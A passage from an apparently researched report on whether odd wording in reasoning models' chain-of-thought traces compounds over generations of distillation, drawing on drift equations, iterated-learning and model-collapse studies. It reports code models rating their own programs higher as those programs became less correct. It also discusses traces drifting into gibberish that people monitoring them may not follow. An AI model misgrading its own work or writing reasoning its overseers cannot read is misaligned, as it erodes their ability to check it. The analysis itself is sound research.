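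Leaving out the reasoning lowered this student's AppWorld score by 11 points and lowered a 32-billion-parameter student's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, by about 7. In the other two comparisons, the difference was under three points. Adding summaries made up the loss in every case, though their lead over full traces was clearly more than chance in only one. When Kopiczko and colleagues put the summaries inside the reasoning block instead of outside it, the smaller student's AppWorld score dropped from 34.5% to 23.4%.

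The method preserves the student's own wording, including any drift. It also needs a student that can already reason. Griot and colleagues got much worse results when they trained pretrained models on answers alone. Their 9-billion-parameter student scored 78.1% with a light form of fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning it scored 55.0%, and nearly every response reached the length limit. A developer who restarts from a base model, as DeepSeek did, must therefore teach it to reason before using this method. Training it on an earlier model's traces would bring back the inheritance problem. Reinforcement learning from scratch would avoid that, but in DeepSeek's comparison it took far more computing power than distillation and produced a weaker model.

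## When small departures add up over generations

Filtering and rewriting can reduce how much odd wording a student takes from its teacher, but they rarely remove all of it, and the student's own reinforcement learning can then add more. Whether drift keeps growing depends on the balance between the two. A simple equation shows how:

d(n+1) = s · d(n) + r

Here d(n) is how far generation n's traces depart from ordinary language at the end of its training, s is the carry-over rate and r is the new drift. The equation is an illustration that nobody has fitted to real models, and it assumes that s and r stay the same in every generation.

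If the chain starts from ordinary language, so that d(0) = 0, then for any s other than 1

d(n) = r · (1 + s + s² + … + sⁿ⁻¹) = r · (1 − sⁿ) / (1 − s)

When s is below 1, sⁿ shrinks toward zero and drift approaches r / (1 − s). At that level, each student loses as much drift during fine-tuning as its reinforcement learning puts back. When s is exactly 1, nothing fades and drift grows by r every generation. With r = 1, drift develops as follows:

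| Carry-over rate | Generation 1 | Generation 3 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 | Generation 20 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Levels off at 2 |
| s = 0.9 | 1 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 | Levels off at 10 |
| s = 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Grows steadily |
| s = 1.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 6.1 | 15.9 | 57.3 | Grows exponentially |

The last three rows are hard to tell apart in the early generations. Reasoning models have been on the market for little more than two years, so even a careful record of one company's models might not show whether drift was about to level off.

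The starting point has no effect on the limit. In the earlier invented example, the teacher had 10 odd usages per thousand words and the student's reinforcement learning added 3. Later generations would settle at 5 with a carry-over rate of 0.4, and at 30 with a rate of 0.9.

When s is close to 1, small errors in estimating it change the limit a great deal. Raising s from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the limit from 10 to 20, and raising it to 0.99 gives a limit of 100. The available estimates, such as the 1.04 for "Wait" in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiment, are far too rough to show which of these values applies. Because the limit is so sensitive to s, even imperfect cleaning is worthwhile. If rewriting the traces lowered s from 0.9 to 0.6, the limit would fall from 10 to 2.5.

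At the limit with s = 0.9, a student enters reinforcement learning with a drift of 9 and leaves with 10. A researcher who compared the model before and after that stage would see a change of just 1 and could easily conclude that drift was minor.

The equation also treats drift as a single quantity, as if every generation moved the same way. Suppose instead that drift has a direction as well as a size, and that each generation's new drift points in a direction unrelated to the earlier ones. The squares of the sizes then add, on average:

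E‖d(n+1)‖² = s² · E‖d(n)‖² + r²

If each generation drifts in an independent direction, the typical size of the total drift levels off at r / √(1 − s²). For s = 0.9 and r = 1, that is about 2.3, compared with 10 if every generation drifts in the same direction. Even with s = 1, drift would reach only about 4.5 after 20 generations. This case is relevant because Sullivan and Koller found signs that separate runs drift in different directions, but successive generations are not separate runs. A length penalty, for instance, would favor clipped wording in every generation. Shorthand could therefore build up at roughly the full rate while arbitrary vocabulary built up more slowly.

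### What would make drift compound

Fine-tuning alone pushes the carry-over rate, s, toward 1 but not above it. Filtering the teacher's traces before training can push s above 1, because the student then learns from an unrepresentative sample of the teacher's writing. In the "behold" example, keeping only correct traces raised the word's share from 25% to 30%. If people use the word 1% of the time, filtering increased the departure from human usage from 24 to 29 points. A student that copied the filtered traces perfectly would have a carry-over rate of about 1.2.

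The settings for generating traces can have a similar effect. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, warn that a low temperature, which makes a model favor its likeliest tokens, removes rare patterns from the text it generates. Low temperatures also strengthen habits that are already dominant. Suppose a teacher writes "watchers" in 60% of the places where a person would write "readers". At a temperature of 0.7, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5^(1/0.7) ≈ 1.8, and "watchers" appears in 64% of those places. A word the teacher chooses 25% of the time would fall to 17%.

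Drift can also increase by spreading to new kinds of tasks. If a teacher model uses private shorthand only for programming and its student also uses it for mathematics, the student's average drift may exceed the teacher's. This source of increase ends once the shorthand has spread to every kind of task.

Compounding in the stricter sense means that r depends on d. If the new drift is r₀ + k · d(n), the equation becomes

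d(n+1) = (s + k) · d(n) + r₀

and drift levels off only if s + k is below 1. With s = 0.9, a k of 0.05 doubles the limit, and a k of 0.15 produces exponential growth, even though no student copies more than its teacher's drift.

The sign of k probably differs between habits. When reinforcement learning raises a word's log-odds by a fixed amount, a rare word's frequency grows roughly in proportion to how common it already is. So k should be positive for odd words that accompany successful methods, average about zero for words unrelated to success, and be negative for most gibberish, which tends to lower the reward.

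Another reason to expect a positive k is that a model reads its own trace as it writes. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proposes that a model's context can deteriorate during a long chain of thought. If so, an inherited oddity near the start of a trace could make later ones more likely, giving reinforcement learning more of them to reward. The DeepSeek V3.2 traces that grew more clipped as they went on are consistent with this but don't show that an inherited habit was the cause.

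Any exponential growth must eventually stop, because a word can't appear in more than 100% of the places where it fits, and a trace too garbled to reach the right answer gets no reward.

### Why repeated copying might wash out odd wording

Language evolution researchers have for decades studied iterated learning, in which each person learns a language from the previous learner's utterances and then produces utterances for the next. Their results give some reason to expect that copying would pull reasoning traces back toward ordinary language.

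Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, modeled learners who begin with a prior, P(h), the probability they give to each possible language h before hearing anything. After hearing utterances x, a learner calculates

P(h | x) = P(x | h) · P(h) / P(x)

and adopts a language at random according to these probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability of a distant learner speaking a given language converges to that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner heard. The first learner's data enters the chain once, while the prior influences every learner. Kalish (2007) reported an experiment in which people learned mathematical functions from one another in a chain, and the results also converged on the learners' own biases.

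With only two languages, say ordinary wording and odd wording, the model has the same form as the drift equation. Let a be the chance that a learner taught in ordinary wording ends up with the odd kind, and b the chance that one taught in odd wording returns to the ordinary kind. The probability of odd wording is then

P(n+1) = (1 − a − b) · P(n) + a

so 1 − a − b plays the part of s and a plays the part of r. If a is 1% and b is 9%, odd wording settles at 10% and s is 0.9.

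A reasoning model's closest equivalent to a prior is its state before it trains on traces. If a developer restarts each generation from a base model trained mostly on human text, each new model begins with a tendency toward ordinary English. This is the best argument that drift would fade between rounds of reinforcement learning.

However, a large set of consistent examples can outweigh the prior. Suppose a learner initially assigns a 1% probability to an unusual usage, and its teacher uses the unusual form 95% of the time, where an ordinary speaker would use it 5% of the time. One example of the unusual form raises the probability to 16%, two raise it to 78%, and three to almost 99%. With hundreds of thousands of traces, b could be close to zero for any usage that appears regularly. The theorem would still hold, but convergence could take far more generations than any company will train.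 If a and b are both exactly zero, the last learner uses the same language as the first.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, derived a related result for simple neural networks trained by gradient descent. In a network with one layer of weights, the strength w of a pattern at the end of generation G is

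w(G) = (1 − e^(−δt/τ)) · w(G−1) + e^(−δt/τ) · w₀

where t is the training time, δ reflects how prominent the pattern is in the inputs, τ sets the speed of learning and w₀ is the strength before training. The carry-over rate is therefore 1 − e^(−δt/τ). If one pass through the data gives a rate of 0.63, two passes give 0.86 and three give 0.95. Real language models are much more complicated, but the formula suggests why longer fine-tuning would preserve more drift. It also shows the advantage of restarting. When w₀ is the base model's value, each generation moves part of the way back to the base. When the developer continues training the old model, w₀ is the old model's own value and nothing fades.

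### What survives the copying

Copying favors some features of a language over others. Kirby, Griffiths and Smith (2014), in *Iterated learning and the evolution of language*, review evidence that languages with reusable parts emerge from unstructured ones when each learner sees only limited examples.

Jarvis and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Kirby in which people learned invented names for moving colored shapes. The names began as random strings, and each participant's answers became the next one's lessons. Within a few generations, the participants were reusing a small set of names. They called everything that moved horizontally "tuge", whatever its shape or color. In a second experiment, when several scenes had the same name, the experimenters taught the next person only one of them. Names with meaningful parts then emerged, including a prefix "l-" for blue objects and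 a suffix "-plo" for bouncing ones.

If reasoning models behave similarly, stray gibberish should fade because a student model can't learn a rule for producing it. A regular oddity, such as always dropping articles or always writing "watchers" for "readers", is easy to learn and could survive many rounds. Checking final answers works a little like the second experiment, since it preserves distinctions that the answer depends on, but it doesn't protect those that matter only to a human reader.

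Several assumptions behind the convergence result also fail in the loop. Griffiths and Kalish assume that all learners have the same prior, but a base model's prior changes if its pretraining data includes old traces. They also found that when learners always adopt the most probable language, the outcome depends on the amount of data as well as the prior. Finally, their learners do not undergo reinforcement learning between lessons, whereas in the loop, reinforcement learning adds new drift every time. A developer could reduce the accumulated drift by copying twice between rounds of reinforcement learning, using a fresh base model each time. With s = 0.9 and r = 1, the limit would fall from 10 to r / (1 − s²), about 5.3.

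In a small-scale experiment, *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) started with a model trained on human data, then alternated reward-based training on a task with imitation. This method preserved grammatical structure better than standard methods and also did better on the task. The result is encouraging because the procedure reduced drift and resembles the reasoning loop.

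In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, though, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found that models trained with this method gave human text a lower probability than models trained on the task and on human examples together. That counts as drift under Sullivan and Koller's definition. The joint method collapsed late in training, and Lu and colleagues got better results in a translation game by combining the two methods. These models were conversational agents that wrote no reasoning traces, so the experiments provide little evidence about the size of s or r in a modern reasoning model.

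### Model collapse

The best-known research on training models with model-written text concerns the loss of information about the original human data, which is a different problem from drift in reasoning language. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed that this loss can occur over successive generations. Rare events begin to disappear in early collapse, and by late collapse the output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually has much less variety.

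They identify three sources of error:

- A finite sample may leave out rare events.
- A model may be unable to represent the true distribution, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks.
- The training procedure may fail to find the best model even with unlimited data.

Sampling error is the main source of departures that add up over generations. An event with probability q is missing from a sample of M independent items with probability (1 − q)^M. A word used once in 10,000 words has a 37% chance of being absent from a 10,000-word sample. In the simplest mathematical model, each generation exactly reproduces the word frequencies in its training sample, so a missing word can never return, and eventually only one word remains.

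Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a very small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They had it continue each 64-token passage, used the continuations to train the next generation, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34, which is roughly equivalent to choosing among 34 equally likely tokens at every step. Later generations trained without any original data still learned part of the task but lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Keeping a tenth of the original data limited this to a minor loss.

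When given a prompt about church architecture, the ninth-generation model responded with a list of jackrabbits with different-colored tails. Penalizing repetition did not solve the problem and made later models worse.

Later generations produced more of the sequences that were likely under the original model, but also some that it would almost never have produced. Collapse can therefore introduce strange text as well as remove variety.

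This experiment is historically important, but it is a poor guide to how fast a large modern loop would change. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) calculated that, in simple models, the number of generations needed to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original data. In a set the size of DeepSeek's, even a word that makes up one token in a million would appear about 4,300 times, so sampling error alone would take a very long time to remove it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) and similar results also suggest that keeping the original data alongside the new can prevent collapse.

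### Retraining on selected outputs

Developers don't usually train on everything a model writes. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyzed what happens when someone generates several outputs, keeps the preferred one and trains the next model on it. Let ρ(x) be the reward for output x. If the selection is from a very large number of candidates, each round changes the probability of x from p_t(x) to

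p_{t+1}(x) ∝ p_t(x) · exp(ρ(x))

After t rounds, the model is

p_t(x) ∝ p_0(x) · exp(t · ρ(x))

This matches the formula for the best model under a KL penalty, with β equal to 1/t. Ten rounds of selection have the same effect as one round of ideal reinforcement learning with a β of 0.1. The penalty's effective strength falls with each generation, even though no one has changed a setting.

In the long run, the model writes only the outputs with the highest reward, in the same proportions as the original model wrote them. Wording that doesn't affect the reward therefore stops drifting. If the reward depends only on correctness, the share of traces containing "behold" settles at 30%, the same as among the original model's correct traces.

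That result assumes that the student reproduces the selected traces perfectly and so never makes mistakes. A real student may adopt the careful method but still make mistakes. If both methods keep their success rates from the earlier example, each round of filtering doubles the odds of the careful method. The share of solutions with "behold" then rises from 25% to 30%, then 34%, then 37%, and approaches 40%. The carry-over rate starts at about 1.2 and falls toward 1. Selection can therefore make drift grow for a few generations before it levels off.

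Ferbach and colleagues also showed how selection for one property can change another. They repeatedly retrained an image generator on its own pictures, favoring those that a classifier could label with high confidence. The proportions of the ten kinds of object became increasingly unequal, even though the reward did not favor any particular kind. This was presumably because some kinds are easier to classify than others. The filter for correct answers made "behold" more common in the same way.

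The analysis assumes that the selection standard stays fixed, which is realistic for an answer key or a set of software tests but less so for a model that judges writing. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studied preferences that change along with the generator and found that this alters where the process settles. It lists drifting preferences and loss of diversity among the risks. If a developer trains each new judge on recent traces, the judge may come to treat odd wording as normal, and r would then increase with d.

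### Carrying over the weights as well as the data

In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison between restarting from a base model and continuing to train the old one. They ran OPT-125m through 50 generations on technical documentation. In each generation, the previous model continued 1,000 short passages, and the new model trained only on those continuations. One chain of models restarted from the same base every time, while the other kept the previous generation's weights.

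To measure variety, Gu and colleagues gave each generation the same prompts and converted each response into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. They calculated the logarithm of a determinant, which falls as the responses become more alike. It dropped by about 151 in the chain that restarted and by about 1,537 in the chain that didn't. If the drop is spread evenly over the 384 dimensions, the variance per dimension fell to roughly 67% of its original value with restarting and to about 2% without it. The decline in the chain without restarting became much faster around generation 20.

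A more conservative measure gave a different result, dropping by 142 in the chain that restarted but only by about 2 in the chain that kept its weights. Gu and colleagues explain that this measure is a loose bound that can miss a real contraction, and they treat the disagreement between the measures as a warning sign of early collapse. That is plausible, and phrase repetition also increased more in the second chain. Still, the tenfold difference depends on the choice of measure and comes from one small model and one kind of text.

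The result supports the view that restarting from a base model limits what builds up over generations. But the experiment measured loss of variety and included no reinforcement learning, so the same ratio may not apply to drift.

### Code models trained on their own work

A training loop that filters its data can still go wrong if the filters check too little. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained four code models for five rounds on programs the models had written. In each round, they fine-tuned the next model on 5,000 selected programs.

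They compared no filter with two kinds of filter. Fixed filters checked whether a program compiled, or whether it was long enough and not too repetitive. In self-review, the model scored its own programs and kept the highest-scoring quarter. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, for the best filter of each kind.

| Model | Before the loop | No filter | Fixed filter | Self-review |
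|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model got much worse under every filter. For the Qwen model, requiring programs to compile meant that 89.8% of the selected programs ran, up from 33.4%, but a program can run and still give the wrong answer.

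Self-review had another weakness. In the clearest case, the models scored their own programs higher as the programs became less correct. Song and colleagues prove that a filter has no effect on training if the reviewer is equally likely to accept everything the model tends to write, and they conclude that stable training requires outside verification. Their benchmark results support this conclusion only weakly, since the fixed filters failed too and self-review did better for three of the four models in the table. None of the filters checked whether a program solved the problem, so the study did not test the kind of verification that reasoning models usually get.

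### How collapse differs from drift

The reasoning loop does check whether answers are right, which should prevent much of the decline that Song and colleagues saw. DeepSeek's Dev3, for example, learned from Dev2's traces without a noticeable loss of mathematical ability. But wording usually has no comparable outside check, so the language can drift even while the answers stay accurate.

Collapse comes mainly from imperfect sampling and learning, whereas reinforcement learning shifts the language further even if the student copies every trace perfectly. Larger training sets slow collapse because rare words are less likely to disappear by chance, but they worsen drift because the student learns its teacher's habits more thoroughly, which brings s closer to 1.

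Drift does not always reduce variety. A model that replaces "readers" with "watchers" can write about as many different things as before, so a measure like Gu and colleagues' might not detect the change. Sullivan and Koller's measure rises both when a model develops new usages and when it only loses old ones. Distinguishing these cases requires looking for new words and meanings as well as counting the missing ones.

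Xie and Hu also distinguish collapse from the transfer of traits by distillation, which doesn't necessarily make a model less capable. They note that research on this transfer has focused on a single round, and suggest studying whether traits persist over several.

Collapse could nevertheless make drift harder to reverse. Suppose reinforcement learning has led a model to write "watchers" 99.9% of the time where a person would write "readers", and its successor's training data contains 1,000 such places. There is a 37% chance that "readers" appears in none of them. A successor that continues from the old weights would then get no examples of "readers" from this data, and if it stopped writing the word, reinforcement learning couldn't reward it. A successor that restarts from a base model would still have learned "readers" from human text.

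## Whether fresh human-written text keeps the language in place

Developers could try to limit drift by adding human-written text to each generation's training data. Most research on this remedy concerns model collapse, and its main finding is that training loops that keep some original data usually stop getting worse. Reasoning traces are a harder case because human text may have little influence on the part of the model's writing that drifts.

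### Keeping the original data

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* compared two ways of training a series of models on earlier models' output. In one, each model's output replaces all earlier data. In the other, the output is added to the original data and everything that earlier models wrote. The researchers used language models with 9 to 125 million parameters and TinyStories, a large set of simple children's stories. In every round they trained a new model from scratch, had it write as much text as the original set contained, and used that text in the next round.

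With replacement, the models got steadily worse at predicting original stories they had not seen. By the eighth round, one wrote about "Grandma's possibilitant". With accumulation, the error stayed level or fell. The larger training set does not explain the difference, because performance still declined, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the data but let the model-written set grow to the same size. Results were similar for a model that generates molecular structures. For an image generator, accumulation only slowed the decline, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

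A simple linear model shows why keeping old data helps. Each generation estimates the effects of k variables from T new data points, with noise of variance σ². After n rounds the error is

replacement: C · n

accumulation: C · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ C · π²/6

where C = σ²k / (T − k − 1). In round i, the newest data makes up only 1/i of the collection, so its random errors move the estimate 1/i as far and add 1/i² to the squared error. The sum never exceeds about 1.64, however long the loop runs.

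This limit depends on each round's errors being independent of the earlier ones. If reinforcement learning pushes the wording in the same direction every time, the shifts add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which has no limit but grows very slowly. For a student that copies its training text perfectly, ten generations would then produce 2.9 times as much drift as one, compared with 10 times under replacement.

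GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, the original stories in this study, so the experiment shows the value of a fixed starting point, whether or not humans wrote it. A developer who kept a permanent collection of traces that had already drifted would preserve the drift.

### How much original data is enough

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, derived a condition that guarantees stability. Let λ be the amount of model-made data divided by the amount of original data. A loop that starts close to the best possible model returns to it if

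λ · (1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

Here ε is the distance between the best possible model and the real data, α measures how sharply the training objective peaks at that model, and L limits how much the curvature of the objective varies from one data point to another. When ε is close to zero, the condition is that original data outnumbers model-made data by more than two to one. Each round then leaves at most λ/(1 − λ) of the previous error, or a third when λ is 0.25. This fraction corresponds to the carry-over rate, s.

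The same original data can be reused in every round. Some loops stay stable without meeting the condition. One of Bertrand and colleagues' image generators stayed stable on small photographs even with equal amounts of original and generated data, but on faces it was stable only when λ was below 0.5. They did not test language models.

For reasoning models, the answer depends on what counts as original data. DeepSeek's 600,000 reasoning traces all came from a model, so they include no original data and λ is infinite. If pretraining counts too, the model has trained on trillions of tokens of mostly human text and only about 4.3 billion tokens of fine-tuning data, so λ is tiny and the condition would predict very little drift. Yet the student that Hu and colleagues trained on just 920 traces used R1's "wait" and "alternatively" at close to R1's own rate, despite all the text in its pretraining.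 The share of human text across all of a model's training therefore can't be what matters most. The student learned from the traces last, and in the format it would later use for its own reasoning, whereas Bertrand and colleagues assume that a model learns from original and model-written data at the same time.

A stable loop can also settle in the wrong place. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, analyzed linear models trained on a mixture in which a share p of the data is synthetic. With n data points in total, the error is approximately

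σ²k/n + p²c²

where c² measures how far the synthetic data departs from the real data. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. With c² = 1, a synthetic share of 20% leaves a permanent error of 0.04, and a share of 1% leaves 0.0001. "Strong" therefore refers to the persistence of the error and not to its size. In a test with GPT-2 models and simple stories, moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from additional data.

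Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that removing the problem requires discarding nearly all the synthetic data. When they repeated the mixing over several rounds, the initial mismatch shrank to a fraction p of its size each time, but the result was still worse than training on the real portion alone. This is a serious objection to mixing if the aim is to reproduce the original data. But a developer trains on reasoning traces to get a model that solves problems better than it would if it learned only from human text, so discarding the traces would defeat the purpose.

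Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute much of the disagreement in this field to differing definitions of model collapse, of which they found eight in 28 papers. Some researchers count any increase in error as collapse, while others count only an error that grows without limit. On this reading, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* and Dohmatob and colleagues are compatible, because an error can stay bounded without returning to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues expect the error of models pretrained on web data to stay bounded, but some rare kinds of text to disappear.

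In one of their examples, someone fits a bell curve to some data, draws new data from the curve, fits another curve to that, and so on. The curves get narrower, which is collapse in the usual sense, but the error grows without limit because the center of the curve wanders away from where it began. Drift in wording resembles this wandering more than the narrowing.

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that experiments with replacement are unrealistic, since developers don't delete the internet after training a model. This argument is convincing for pretraining but less so for reasoning traces, where developers have a good reason to use only the newest model's output: that model solves the most problems. DeepSeek took the reasoning examples for its main fine-tuning set from Dev2, its latest model at the time. Replacement may therefore be normal at the stage where student models learn how to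 write a trace.

### Human text in the drift equation

Xie and Hu describe each generation's training data as a mixture of human text and the previous model's output. If a share h of the reasoning text is human-written and free of drift, the average drift in the training text is (1 − h) · d(n), and the equation for drift over generations becomes

d(n+1) = s(1 − h) · d(n) + r

Drift then levels off at r / (1 − s(1 − h)). With s = 0.9 and r = 1, making 20% of the text human-written lowers the effective carry-over rate to 0.72 and the limit from 10 to about 3.6. A human share of 5% would lower the limit to 6.9, and a share of 50% would lower it to 1.8, so the first few percent lower the limit the most. If s were 1.1, drift would grow exponentially without human text, but a human share above about 9% would prevent this by bringing the effective rate below 1. No amount of human text in fine-tuning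 can lower drift below r, because reinforcement learning comes afterwards.

If the training set grows, keeping the human share constant takes more and more human text. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, tested what happens when the supply doesn't keep up. Each stage added the same amount of new human text, while the latest model regenerated all the older text. The human share fell from 100% to about 15% over six stages. They could not reliably observe collapse in their small Llama and Gemma models with fewer than six stages, so a shorter experiment might have made the human text seem sufficient.

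The table uses the drift equation to roughly compare these arrangements. It assumes that students copy perfectly (s = 1), that r is 1 and always points the same way, and that, where text accumulates, each generation adds the same amount.

| What each generation trains on | Generation 1 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 | Generation 20 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The previous model's traces only | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Grows steadily |
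| A fixed amount of new human text, plus older text that the latest model has rewritten | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | 10.5 | Grows half as fast |
| One-fifth human text, four-fifths the previous model's traces | 1 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.9 | Levels off at 5 |
| The original human text and every earlier model's traces | 1 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.6 | Grows ever more slowly |

Keeping old traces works well here because the early ones contain little drift. It would work less well for a developer who started keeping them only after several generations.

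Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues also changed the training so that the model ignores any token it already predicts with high confidence. Their models could then train on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing. This would probably not help with drift, because a student is least confident about its teacher's unusual words and would still learn from them.

Real mixtures may not follow the simple formula, partly because the human share has to be measured in tokens, and human solutions are often much shorter than model traces. If a fifth of the examples are human solutions of 500 tokens and the rest are traces of 5,000 tokens, human text makes up only 2.4% of the tokens. The limit would then be about 8.2 instead of 3.6.

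A student may also learn two separate styles instead of the average that the formula assumes. Suppose it writes like a person in 20% of its traces and like its teacher in the other 80%. If the human style gives a correct answer 40% of the time and the teacher's style 80%, then keeping only the traces with correct answers reduces the human style's share to 11%. Reinforcement learning would also favor the teacher's style because it is correct more often, so the effect of the human text could weaken within a single generation.

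Other effects could make human text more valuable than the formula implies. Even a few human examples keep the student using some ordinary words, which reinforcement learning can then reward. Human text might also reduce the new drift, r, by giving the model a stronger tendency to use ordinary wording at the start of reinforcement learning. No study seems to have measured how s or r changes with the share of human reasoning text.

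### Models that drifted away from English

The closest experiments come from research on pairs of models that communicate in English to complete a task. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) used translation as the task. One model translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both had first learned from human translations, but further training rewarded only the German. The English then drifted from normal usage. Its position was much like that of a reasoning trace, which comes between the question and the rewarded answer.

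The researchers tried two ways to limit drift. One rewarded English to which a separate language model assigned high probability, which helped preserve syntax. The other tied each English message to a picture of what it described, which helped preserve meaning. Using both worked best. Rewarding likely English is therefore not enough on its own, since fluent sentences can still lose their meaning when nothing connects them to what they describe.

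The caption test by Lazaridou and colleagues used an even tighter anchor, since people had written every message, and pragmatic drift still occurred.

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* relied on human text mainly at the start. In each cycle, the researchers copied the current student to make a teacher, trained the teacher on the task for a while, and then had the student imitate the teacher's messages. They compared this with a KL penalty that pulled the messages toward a language model trained on human picture captions:

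D_KL(P ‖ Q) = E_P[log P] − E_P[log Q]

P is the communicating model's distribution and Q is the caption model's. The penalized model scored worse on both the task and the language than one trained without the penalty. The researchers mainly blamed the penalty's first term, which favors random variety. When they removed it, so that the model was rewarded only for wording to which the caption model assigned a high probability, both scores rose above those of the unpenalized model. But the language still drifted more than it did with seeded iterated learning.

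Mixing human examples into training throughout is closer to supplying fresh human-written text, but in Lu and colleagues' follow-up study this was the method that collapsed late in training. In these experiments, human text slowed the drift but did not stop it.

These models were small and wrote short messages. One of the caption models had a single layer, and none of the models produced anything like a reasoning trace of several thousand words. Their drift was also easier to measure than drift in reasoning traces. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a survey of the field, lists the usual measures, including overlap with human reference texts and probability under a language model. Researchers can compare a model's translation of a French sentence with a human translation, but they have no human reference for the reasoning behind a new coding problem.

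### Whether human text reaches the trace

In the translation game, the human examples and the drifting messages were the same kind of text. A reasoning model, however, writes in at least two settings, its trace and its final answer. Korbak and colleagues point out that when a developer prompts an ordinary model to think step by step, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful as the rest of its output. In a reasoning model, the trace can instead serve as a hidden variable in the computation, and reinforcement learning adjusts it according to its effect on the answer. Training such a model on articles and books teaches it to write articles and books, but may have little effect on the language of its traces.

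Drift therefore probably depends on the human share of the text that the model treats as reasoning. For a training set that is half human articles and half model-written traces, with s = 0.9, the formula predicts that drift will level off at 1.8. But if the model keeps the two kinds of writing entirely separate, the human share within traces is zero and the limit is still 10. The true figure is likely somewhere in between, since the same parameters produce both kinds of text.

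In the experiment with labeled styles, a student wrote in its own style or its teacher's according to the label in the prompt, which shows that a model can keep two styles quite separate. The markers around a reasoning trace could easily act as such a label. *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT* mentions that GPT-5 has produced gibberish in its traces, even though it writes ordinary prose for its users.

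A developer could avoid this problem by putting human reasoning inside the trace, in the same format and on the same kinds of problems, but it is hard to find enough of it.

### The supply of human reasoning

People mostly publish finished arguments. A textbook proof leaves out the approaches that failed, and a forum answer rarely includes the confusion that came before it. Psychologists record people thinking aloud, and some lectures and live programming videos show something similar, but these records seem unlikely to approach the size of DeepSeek's training set.

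The records that exist may not be in good English either. If 1a3orn is right that some clipped traces imitate hurried human notes, training on more notes could make the traces more clipped. Sullivan and Koller's definition compares a model's output with what people would write in response to the same prompt, so the comparison depends on whether those people are writing for themselves or for a reader. For monitoring, explanations written for a reader would be better to train on, even though they are a less accurate record of how people think.

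A company could pay people to produce new examples. A fifth of DeepSeek's set would be about 160,000 traces, each around 4,000 words long. At 150 spoken words a minute, recording them would take one person about 36 working years. At $50 an hour, that would cost roughly $3.6 million, or twelve times what DeepSeek estimates it spent on R1-Zero, R1 and their fine-tuning data together. A large AI company could afford that. But the estimate assumes people solve each problem as fast as they can talk, and the hardest ones could take an expert hours or days.

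Collecting human reasoning from the web is cheaper but less reliable. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, argue that developers must now assume any large web crawl is contaminated with model-written text, and that accumulating human data works only for those who can tell it from model-written text. Their detector scores a whole collection of documents on its variety of words, its rare phrases and how much several language models disagree about how predictable it is. In small tests it could rank collections by contamination, but it needs a reference sample from before generative models spread. With a simple threshold, it flagged clean text four times as often as intended, though better calibration largely corrected this.

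Myakala and colleagues paid special attention to legal, clinical and programming text, because human writing in these fields is repetitive and a detector may misclassify it as model-written. Mathematical working is repetitive too, so a carelessly designed filter might remove much of the human reasoning that a developer wants to keep.

A simpler test is to check when a page was archived. Pages archived before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 are very unlikely to contain traces from a modern reasoning model. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading companies have already collected text from when the internet was mostly human-written. Bertrand and colleagues' result doesn't require new data in each round, so such an archive could be reused indefinitely to keep the language in place. It wouldn't cover recent events, but the language people use to explain an argument changes slowly.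 The archive would solve the contamination problem, but it would still consist mostly of finished arguments, with little of the working people did to reach them.

### Pretraining as a reset

Pretraining is the most regular source of human text across model generations, and each new base model trained mostly on human writing starts again from human wording. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no leading model, up to early 2025, whose developer had started from the previous model's parameters. The leading models they list include GPT-4, Gemini and DeepSeek-V3.

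However, a reset mainly removes oddities that are rare in the selected traces, as with DeepSeek's restart from V3-Base. Common ones can return during fine-tuning, as R1's "wait" did in Hu and colleagues' student model.

The reset also weakens if old traces get into the pretraining data. After fine-tuning, a student's drift is approximately

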